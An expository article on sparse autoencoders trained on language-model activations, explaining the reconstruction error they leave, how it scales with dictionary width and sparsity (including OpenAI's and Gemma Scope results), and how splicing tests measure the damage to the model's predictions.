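# Rare features and unexplained variance in sparse dictionaries of language model activations

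## What does a sparse dictionary explain, and what does it leave over?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those states into parts a person can interpret. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and approximates each internal state as a sum of a few of them. The sum does not match the original exactly, even when the dictionary has millions of entries. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the remainder: features too rare for the SAE to have learned, noise, structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express, and errors that the SAE itself adds.

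### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or list, of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Later layers use this activation as input.

Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the model represents properties of the text as directions, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for whichever properties are present, each scaled by its strength:

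$$x = b + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is a direction of length 1, $a_i$ is the strength of property $i$ on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. The properties are the model's features. Plausible examples are "the text is in French" and "this word is part of a street name", but nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model. On any one token, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero.

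Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that earlier statements of the hypothesis combined the claim that each feature occupies a single direction with the claim that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. A feature can satisfy it and still have several dimensions. The days of the week, for instance, might lie on a circle in a plane, which would make them a feature manifold, a feature whose values form a curve or surface. An SAE represents features as single directions, so it has to cover such a circle with several of them.

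A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent more than $d$ features if their directions overlap a little, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained small networks on synthetic data and found that superposition helps when features are sparse. It also causes interference, in which a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others.

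Sparsity limits the interference between features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at once. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. The dot product of an activation with one feature's direction is therefore that feature's strength plus a stray contribution from each other active feature, which is around 0.036 times the other feature's strength and random in sign. If all active features have equal strength, the stray contributions total roughly a fifth of the signal ($\sqrt{33} \times 0.036$). If all 16,384 features were active at equal strength, the stray contributions would total more than four times the signal, making the reading useless.

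### How a sparse autoencoder works

The aim of an SAE is to recover the separate directions from activations in superposition. Its first half, the encoder, computes one number for each of $N$ latents, which are the entries of the dictionary:

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a detector for one latent. Its dot product with the centred activation, plus a bias, gives a raw score, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that remain active:

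$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j d_j$$

where $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of latent $j$. The formula has the same shape as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. If training goes well, each $d_j$ lies close to some true $v_i$, and $f_j$ is close to its strength $a_i$, but nothing guarantees this. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, accordingly keep the word "latent" for the learned directions and distinguish them from the features that the model supposedly represents.

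Training needs no labels. It adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty $S$ that grows as more latents become active, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser description. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) observes that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making the description sparser typically makes the reconstruction worse.

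Early SAEs used the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which sets negative scores to zero, and penalised the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm). That penalty also shrinks the values of correctly active latents, so reconstructions come out too small. Two later designs reduce this problem. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores on each token and needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) adopted this design for language models. A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves scores above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

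An SAE's width is its number of latents, $N$, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for Google's 2025 Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to a million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to part of that release, recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most uses, so a few dozen latents have to describe each activation.

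### Measuring the remainder

The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$. To compare errors across layers and models, whose activations differ greatly in length, researchers divide the mean squared error by the variance of the activations. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the data set. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than a constant guess at the mean. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalised MSE, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report one minus it, the explained variance.

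Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers and whose three features lie along the three axes. An SAE of width 2 has learned the first two features exactly and has no latent for the third. (Real SAEs have far more latents than dimensions; the toy case reverses this to stay legible.)

| Token | Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 0 |
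| 2 | (0, 3, 0) | 1 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 0) | 2 | (4, 3, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 4 |

Four latent activations over four tokens give an L0 of 1. The mean squared error is 4/4 = 1. The mean activation vector is (2, 1.5, 0.5), and the average squared distance of the four activation vectors from it is 7, so the FVU is 1/7, or about 14 percent. The SAE explains 86 percent of the variance with two of the three features, but it reconstructs nothing on token 4.

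An SAE can have a low FVU even if its latents don't match features. Adding a third latent to the toy SAE, for the third axis, reduces the FVU to 0 with an L0 of 1.25. If we then add a fourth latent that points along (4, 3, 0), token 3 needs one latent instead of two, so L0 drops back to 1 and the reconstruction is still perfect. A loss that penalises L0 is therefore lower with the fourth latent, even though that latent represents two features that happened to occur together rather than a single feature of the toy model. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every direction, without finding any structure.

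### Weak features

The error from a missing feature depends on how often the feature occurs and how strong it is when it does. Suppose feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, its firing probability, always with magnitude $m_i$. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the features' contributions add, so the average squared length of the activation (leaving out any constant offset) is $\sum_i p_i m_i^2$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses this result in its analysis of SAE errors. Feature $i$ contributes a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)m_i^2$, which is close to $p_i m_i^2$ when the feature is rare. If the magnitude varies between tokens, its mean square replaces $m_i^2$.

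By the approximate formula, a common but faint feature, present on one token in ten with magnitude 0.5, contributes 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 to the variance. A rare but strong feature, present on one token in 100,000 with magnitude 10, contributes 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001. The rare feature is twenty times as strong when present but adds only 1/25 as much to the variance. Leaving it out adds a squared error of 100 on each token where it occurs, compared with 0.25 for the faint feature, but this error almost disappears in an average over all tokens.

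Both features are weak in the sense that an SAE gains little from learning them, but training treats them differently. Suppose that one latent can reconstruct each feature perfectly and that the loss charges $\lambda = 1$ for every active latent. A latent for feature $i$ then removes $p_i m_i^2$ of error and adds $p_i \lambda$ of penalty, a net gain of

$$p_i\,(m_i^2 - \lambda)$$

For the rare strong feature this is 0.00001 × 99, which is tiny but positive, so learning it would lower the loss of an SAE with latents to spare. For the common faint feature it is 0.1 × (0.25 − 1) = −0.075, so a latent for it would raise the loss at any width. Adding latents can therefore capture features that are missed only because they are rare, but not features that are too faint.

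This calculation extends a model from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) by letting feature magnitudes vary. In the simplest case of the original model, every feature has magnitude 1, and an SAE with $N$ latents does best by learning the $N$ most frequent features. The model assumes that features are perpendicular and that each latent serves a single feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features violate the first assumption, as superposition implies, and that trained SAEs can violate the second.

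### Zipf's law

What an SAE of a given width leaves out thus depends heavily on how quickly firing probabilities fall from the commonest feature to the rarest. The standard model for such a decline comes from the study of word counts. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank: the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the tenth about a tenth as often. Applied to features, with an adjustable steepness, it reads

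$$p_i = p_1\, i^{-s}$$

where $i$ is the frequency rank and $s$ is the rank exponent. Zipf's law proper is the case $s = 1$. Small changes in $s$ have large effects far down the list. If the commonest feature is present on one token in ten, the others occur as follows:

| Rank exponent $s$ | Feature of rank 1,000 | Feature of rank 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 token in 316 | 1 token in 10,000 |
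| 1 | 1 token in 10,000 | 1 token in 10 million |
| 1.5 | 1 token in 316,000 | 1 token in 10 billion |

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. In a sample of that size, the millionth feature would appear about 4 million times if $s = 0.5$, 4,000 times if $s = 1$, and four times if $s = 1.5$.

Word frequencies sum to 1 because each position in a text holds one word. Many features can be present on the same token, so their firing probabilities sum to the average number of features present per token.

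The power law for features is an assumption, which Michaud and colleagues adopt because it reproduces how SAE loss falls with width. They say that nobody knows the true distribution of feature frequencies. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also uses a Zipf distribution for one set of synthetic data, on the ground that representations in large models often have heavy tails. Michaud and colleagues write the exponent as $1+\alpha$, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write it as $\alpha$. Both set $\alpha = 0.5$, so the exponent is 1.5 in Michaud and colleagues' simulation (the last row of the table) and 0.5 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark (the first row).

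In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, frequency almost entirely determines which features contribute little variance. Base firing probabilities run from 0.4 down to 0.0005, a factor of 800, while average magnitudes fall only from 5 to 4, a factor of about 1.6 once squared. This is a result of the benchmark's design, since rare features could in principle offset their rarity by being much stronger than common ones.

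### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Writers on SAEs use "dark matter", a term from astronomy, for what the dictionary leaves out, but they mean different things by it. In a short note of July 2024, Olah used it for features too rare to learn. He argued that the 13 million features his team had found were a small part of the total, based on what Anthropic's model Claude can answer about San Francisco. He also suggested that features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to resolve. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. The note is a conjecture, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the collection that included it like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting.

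Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" for all the variance that an SAE fails to explain, whatever its source, while McDougall and colleagues reserve the term for features that are truly nonlinear. In the model that Engels and colleagues propose, the error has three parts: features for which the SAE has no latent, a dense component of the activation that no sparse sum captures, and the error that the SAE introduces when it gets the directions or strengths of learned features slightly wrong. Dark matter in Olah's sense can only be in the first part.

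Reconstructions can therefore have error even when no feature is missing from the dictionary. If every reconstruction from the toy SAE with one latent for each of its three features is 10 percent too short, the mean squared error is 0.135 and the FVU is about 2 percent. Shortfalls of similar size occur in practice. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of statistics on one SAE for Google's 2024 model Gemma 2 2B, lists a length of 149 for the activations and 138 for the reconstructions, at an L0 of about 80. Missing features may cause some of that gap, since a sum that lacks some of its terms also tends to be shorter, but the two lengths alone do not show how much.

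Conversely, an SAE can miss many features and still leave little variance unexplained. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and the SAE lacks latents for a million features of magnitude 5, each present on one token in a billion. Each feature contributes 25 billionths to the variance. Together they contribute 0.025, which is an FVU of 0.025 percent, far too little to notice in a measured error. If each were present on one token in a million instead, the same features would account for a quarter of the variance.

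## Does the error disappear as the dictionary grows?

If missing features caused all of the reconstruction error, an SAE with enough latents would have almost none. Researchers test this by training SAEs of different widths on the same activations and fitting a curve to the errors. The error does fall as SAEs get wider, but slowly, and the best-fitting curves level off above zero. It is hard to tell whether the error itself would level off, partly because the widest SAEs are the hardest to train properly.

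### OpenAI's scaling law

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained TopK SAEs on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They varied the width $N$ and the number of active latents $k$, which for a TopK SAE is the L0. They trained each SAE until its error had almost stopped improving, and then fitted this formula to the FVU:

$$L(N,k) = A(k)\,N^{-b(k)} + E(k)$$

$$A(k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k}, \qquad b(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad E(k) = e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

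The first term is the part of the error that extra latents reduce. Because it is a power law, each doubling of the width removes the same percentage of it for a given $k$, about 11 percent at $k = 32$ and 14 percent at $k = 128$. The exponent $b(k)$ sets this percentage and rises with $k$, so widening the dictionary helps more when the SAE can use more latents at once. $A(k)$ sets the overall size of the term.

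The second term, $E(k)$, does not depend on width. It is the error floor, the error that would remain at unlimited width if the formula still held there. Putting numbers into the formula gives these values of the FVU:

| Active latents $k$ | 16,000 latents | 128,000 latents | 16 million latents | Floor $E(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
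| 512 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The column for 16 million latents is an extrapolation, since the fit covers widths of roughly 10,000 to 100,000. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence, so they left it out of this series. At $k = 32$, the supposed floor is the smaller of the two error terms until about 240,000 latents, which is beyond every width in the fit. The formula applies only to small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

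Gao and colleagues included the constant because it substantially improved their fits, not because a theory required it. They write that they did not at first see why the error should have a floor. They tentatively suggest that activations contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which SAEs trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise had a width exponent of only 0.04. For activations of GPT-2 small, which have a similar number of dimensions, the exponent was about 0.26. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.26, and 33 million times as many at 0.04. The error on noise does fall, but an eightfold increase in width reduces it by only 8 percent, so the error is easy to mistake for a constant.

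The experiment shows that noise would bend the curve in the observed way, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Other components that shrink slowly as the dictionary grows would bend it the same way.

Gao and colleagues fitted a second law to SAEs that they trained for the lowest error at a given compute budget, without waiting for convergence. With $C$ as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, it reads

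$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The constant in the compute law is 0.09, roughly half the floor in the table above, although both fits describe SAEs on GPT-4. The first formula gives a floor of 0.09 only at a $k$ of about 360,000, far outside the range where it applies, so a different choice of $k$ cannot explain the gap. The series for the compute law includes SAEs with millions of latents, so it covers more of the decline. This suggests that the constant depends a good deal on which SAEs are included in the fit.

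### Explained variance in published SAEs

Anthropic published its own, much smaller scaling study in April 2024. It trained SAEs on the third layer of a four-layer language model, varying the number of latents and the number of training steps. Compute grows with the product of the two, so for each compute budget the researchers looked for the combination with the lowest loss. The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 norm of the latents. It can therefore fall because the L1 penalty shrinks as well as because reconstruction improves, which makes these results harder to compare with OpenAI's. In related runs on fixed data sets, the loss fell consistently as the researchers added latents, up to several million.

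The same update lists reconstruction errors for SAEs with 131,072 latents. The researchers trained these SAEs on MLP outputs and on the residual stream. An MLP is a sublayer that processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which every sublayer adds its output. Each percentage below is the normalised squared error, with the L0 beside it.

| Activations | Weak sparsity penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
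|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 3.1% (L0 100) | 6.6% (L0 39) | 13.1% (L0 20) |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 6.8% (L0 264) | 12.5% (L0 70) | 18.5% (L0 26) |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 9.5% (L0 82) | 16.3% (L0 33) | 25.5% (L0 9) |

For GPT-4, OpenAI's formula gives an FVU of about 36 percent at the same width and an L0 of 82, compared with 9.5 percent for the residual stream of Anthropic's four-layer model. The two companies trained and normalised differently, so the comparison is only rough. But Gao and colleagues found the same tendency under controlled conditions. Among models that share GPT-4's architecture but differ in size, larger ones needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at $k = 32$, and their error fell more slowly with width. Results from small models therefore probably understate how much variance stays unexplained in large ones.

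The error also varies by layer. Zaher and colleagues measured it for 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's 2024 release, which covers all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In both models, the error rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle, dips, and then rises sharply in the last layers. A higher L0 reduces the error at every layer but leaves this pattern unchanged. The rate at which the error falls as the dictionary grows also varies by layer. It is lowest around the middle layers and near the end of the network, and has a peak about five sixths of the way through, the depth at which OpenAI trained its SAEs on GPT-4. OpenAI's law therefore describes a layer where widening the dictionary may help more than at many others.

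Google DeepMind (2025) announced the newer Gemma Scope 2 in December. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues plot the FVU of residual-stream SAEs against L0 for several widths, but don't tabulate the values. FVU falls as width or L0 increases, as in the earlier work. They also found roughly similar FVU for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They still list measuring what SAEs miss, and how much it matters in practice, as an open problem.

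### Comparing widths at the same L0

Width and L0 can substitute for each other in reducing the error. In the table of values from OpenAI's formula, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 at 16,000 latents lowers the FVU from 0.51 to 0.43. Increasing the width eightfold at $k = 32$ lowers it by about the same amount. If L0 changes along with width, the slope of the curve of FVU against width reflects both effects.

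In SAE designs other than TopK, the researcher usually sets the strength of a sparsity penalty, and the resulting L0 depends on the width, the training time and the data. Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error by less than 1 percent but lowered the L0 by 30 percent. TopK SAEs avoid this variation because the researcher sets $k$ directly.

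A shift of that size can hide the benefit of doubling the width. By OpenAI's formula, an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50 has an FVU of 0.39, and so does an SAE twice as wide with an L0 of 35. At a constant L0, doubling the width would have lowered the FVU to about 0.37. Someone who compared the two SAEs without looking at L0 would conclude that the error had reached its minimum.

Researchers commonly match L0 across dictionary widths in one of two ways. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between L0 and a target, so that SAEs of different widths end up with similar L0s. Zaher and colleagues used SAEs that others had already trained, so they interpolated between SAEs of the same width to estimate the error at an L0 of exactly 50.

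Even at equal L0, a wider SAE has an advantage unrelated to finding features, because its choice of active latents can carry more information. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 330 bits when there are 16,000 to choose from, and about 650 bits when there are 16 million. Gao and colleagues caution that comparing squared errors across widths is therefore not quite fair, since the wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. The looser bottleneck also explains why the error on pure noise falls at all as the dictionary grows.

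### Why a fit can hardly establish a floor

Two invented curves show the problem. Let $r$ be the width divided by 16,000. The first curve has a floor of 0.10, and the second falls to zero:

| Width | $r$ | $0.10 + 0.30\,r^{-0.3}$ | $0.40\,r^{-0.2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 128,000 | 8 | 0.261 | 0.264 |
| 1 million | 64 | 0.186 | 0.174 |
| 1 billion | 64,000 | 0.111 | 0.044 |

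Between 16,000 and 128,000 latents, the curves differ by less than 2 percent. At 1 million, the curve with the floor has an error only 7 percent higher than the curve without one. If the widest SAE's error were 7 percent above the lowest it could reach, a curve without a floor would look like one with a floor. The two predictions differ clearly only at widths far beyond those in the published fits.

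At a fixed L0, two dictionary widths cannot show whether the error falls toward zero as a power law or levels off at a floor, however far apart they are. A power law has two unknowns, and adding a floor makes three. Gemma Scope has only two widths at 62 of the 68 layers Zaher and colleagues studied, so they could estimate a floor only at the other six, three in each model.

At these three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the estimated exponent depends heavily on whether the formula includes a floor. It ranges from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. The measurements are therefore compatible with either a slow decline towards zero, at a rate that differs between layers, or a much faster decline at nearly the same rate in each layer, towards a floor that differs between them.

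Zaher and colleagues also filtered the data for these fits. They dropped widths at which the error rose and widths at which it began to fall faster, because neither pattern fits any curve of the assumed form. They kept 193 of 212 data points. The second filter makes the result less persuasive, because an accelerating decline would be evidence against a floor.

Zaher and colleagues also compared their formula with three alternatives, using a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. The formula with a floor scored best at five of the six layers. One alternative, a sum of two power laws, has no floor, so the comparison gives some support to a constant. But the noise experiment showed that a second power law with a small enough exponent is almost indistinguishable from a constant over the widths available. The score then favours the constant because it has fewer parameters.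 Zaher and colleagues call the evidence from the six layers suggestive.

Gemma Scope 2 is somewhat more useful here. Most layers still have only two widths, but four layers in each model have residual-stream SAEs at 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, with three L0 targets. Four widths are enough to test a curve with three unknowns, but they reach only $r = 64$, where the two invented curves are still nearly the same.

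### Dead latents

A latent is dead if its value has become zero on every token. The reconstruction loss then provides no training signal to change it, so it usually stays dead. An SAE with many dead latents has a smaller working dictionary than its width suggests.

Dead latents become a bigger problem as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures, which substantially increased the error. They also cite the largest SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. By contrast, Anthropic reported less than 1 percent dead latents with the training method it described in April 2024.

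The invented curves show how dead latents can produce a false floor. Suppose that the error truly follows $0.40\,r^{-0.2}$, with no floor, and that no latents are dead at $r = 1$ or $r = 8$. At $r = 64$, suppose that 65 percent are dead, as in the SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE then performs like one with $r = 22.6$, and its error is 0.214 instead of 0.174. The three resulting points, 0.400, 0.264 and 0.214, fit exactly on a curve with a floor of 0.19, which comes entirely from the dead latents.

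Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by initializing each latent's detector to point in the same direction as its dictionary entry, and by adding a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. With both measures, only 7 percent of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. On the curve $0.40\,r^{-0.2}$, losing that share of latents would raise the error by about 1.5 percent, far too little to account for the constant in their law.

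Some latents counted as dead may instead detect rare features. Both companies call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. But a latent that correctly detects a feature present on one token in 10 million would not activate in about 37 percent of samples of that size. A loss term that retrains the latents counted as dead could therefore erase the rarest features that the SAE has learned.

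### Short training

Wider SAEs also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $N^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 and $N^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small. They note that this trend must break at some width, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

Public SAEs are often trained on less data than this. According to Zaher and colleagues, Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with 1 million latents on 16 billion. If 4 billion tokens is the right amount for 16,000 latents, the GPT-4 exponent implies about 60 billion for 1 million latents, so the widest SAEs were trained on roughly a quarter of that. At an L0 of 50, an average latent activates about 12 million times during training in the 16,000-latent SAE and 800,000 times in the 1-million-latent SAE.

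The measurements show signs of undertraining. Most of the data points that Zaher and colleagues removed came from the two largest widths, about 524,000 and 1 million latents, which they attribute to the training schedule. In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE with 128,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at the same L0. Extra latents cannot make the best possible reconstruction worse, so an increase must come from training. Milder undertraining at other layers would not reverse the curve, but it would flatten it at the largest widths, where a floor would also flatten it.

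OpenAI's fit is better evidence for a floor than the fits to Gemma Scope, despite its narrower range of widths, because Gao and colleagues trained each SAE in it close to convergence and few latents were dead. But the error at convergence is the lowest that their training method reaches, and a dictionary of the same width may allow a lower one. For example, they found that at an L0 of 128 the error falls faster with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs on the same activations, so the slope depends on the method as well as the activations.

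### Unlimited width

An ideal SAE has no error floor in the strict mathematical sense, because an infinitely wide one could have a latent for every direction. The constant in OpenAI's formula can therefore hold only over a range of widths. But reconstructing any direction in 768 dimensions with one active latent and at most 10 percent error would take more than $10^{380}$ latents, far more than anyone could train. Real activations need fewer because they do not fill their space evenly, and the number depends on their structure.

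Zaher and colleagues propose that curvature is part of that structure. A few latents can reproduce only a flat region of space. If activations lie on a curved surface, a flat region that touches the surface at one point deviates from it nearby by an amount proportional to the curvature and to the squared distance from that point. This would leave an error even if the activations contained no noise.

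One test of this idea used 150 synthetic surfaces in 128 dimensions and TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents. The same convergence rule applied at every width, so a training schedule that undertrains the wide SAEs can't explain the results. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. For surfaces with an intrinsic dimension of at least seven, that dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider. Curvature was the better predictor of the error left at 4,096 latents, and by itself accounted for 51 percent of its variation, compared with 23 percent for intrinsic dimension.

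Zaher and colleagues argue that with few active latents this error would persist even in an infinitely wide dictionary, but their mechanism does not imply this. As latents become denser, the distance from any activation to the nearest latent shrinks, and the mismatch shrinks with the square of that distance. The experiment better supports an error that declines slowly over practical widths. Their conclusion is more cautious than their argument, saying that SAEs of more widths would be needed at every layer to find out whether the error in real models persists however wide the dictionary becomes.

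## What does the model lose when the reconstruction replaces its activations?

FVU weights all squared error equally, whether or not the language model uses the missing part of the activation. A small error that removes information needed to predict the next word can affect the output more than a large error in directions that later layers don't use. Researchers therefore also measure how much the error changes the model's predictions.

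### Splicing

A splicing test runs the same text through the language model twice. The first run is an ordinary one and gives the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. In the second run, the researcher interrupts the computation at one layer, passes each activation $x$ through the SAE, and puts the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in its place. The later layers then work from $\hat{x}$, with their weights unchanged. The loss gap is the difference between the two runs:

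$$\Delta = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{intact}}$$

The loss gap is measured in nats. A gap of 0.2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token falls by 18 percent, since $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss large changes. Suppose the intact model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "car" 0.1, and the spliced model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next token is "cat", the loss gap is zero, although the second and third choices have changed places. Many researchers therefore also report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full distribution $P$ of the intact model with the distribution $Q$ of the spliced one:

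$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

In the example it is 0.42 nats.

For SAEs of one design at a fixed L0, squared error predicts both measures well. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between squared error and these measures as the width varied. But the relationship differs between designs. On GPT-2 small at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a smaller loss gap than other SAEs with the same squared error, so the direction of the error must matter as well as its size. An average over all text also doesn't show which abilities suffer. Some evaluations that Engels and colleagues list instead run the spliced model on standard language benchmarks.

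### Why "loss recovered" looks so high

Many papers convert the loss gap into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than zeroing the layer scores 0. Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 nats when intact, 2.7 with the reconstruction spliced in and 10.5 with the layer zeroed. The score is then (10.5 − 2.7)/(10.5 − 2.5), or 97.5 percent, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 nats.

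The score is high because its denominator is large. Zeroing the residual stream removes the information that later layers use. The resulting loss of 10.5 is about what a model would get by guessing at random among 36,000 tokens. A predictor that ignored the text and always used overall token frequencies would score 37.5 percent if its loss were 7.5.

Scores from different parts of a model are also hard to compare. Zeroing the output of one MLP leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, so it usually raises the loss much less than zeroing the whole stream. The same increase in loss from a reconstruction therefore gives a lower score for the MLP.

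### Measuring the loss in training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on training compute. Language models trained with more compute have a lower loss, along a fairly smooth curve, so one can use the curve to find how much compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one. The measure is that amount divided by the compute used to train the intact model.

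To see how this differs from loss recovered, suppose that the loss rises by 0.2 nats whenever the training compute falls tenfold. With the losses from the example above, the two measures compare as follows:

| Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.01% |

Real curves get steeper as compute falls, so the shares for the larger gaps would be less extreme. But small differences near the top of the loss-recovered scale would still correspond to large differences in compute.

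In 2024, OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for a single layer of GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered. Splicing it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Making the same comparison for another model requires the curve of loss against training compute for that model's family, which outsiders often lack. The comparison also covers only average loss, and the SAE may damage rare knowledge or particular skills much more than training with less compute would.

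### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

A loss gap could mean that the SAE makes unusually harmful errors, or that any error of that size would do the same damage. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. He used residual-stream SAEs with 32 latents per dimension, or about 25,000 each, and ran the model on 2 million tokens. He compared the effect of replacing each activation with its reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the activation.

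The reconstruction degraded the model's predictions more than the random point did at every layer. Its KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and its loss gap was about two to four times as large. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was lower, between 0.9 and 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for why SAE errors do more damage than random ones. The first was that SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but shortening the original activation to the same length had almost no effect, and restoring the reconstruction to full length did not help. The second was that an SAE can make similar mistakes on every token of a passage, so its errors might accumulate, whereas random errors tend to cancel. But when he replaced the activation of just one token, the KL divergence at that token was still more than twice the random baseline. Many reconstructions were close to the baseline,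 and many others were far worse. The damage did not correlate with how common the token was, although a common token can carry a rare feature.

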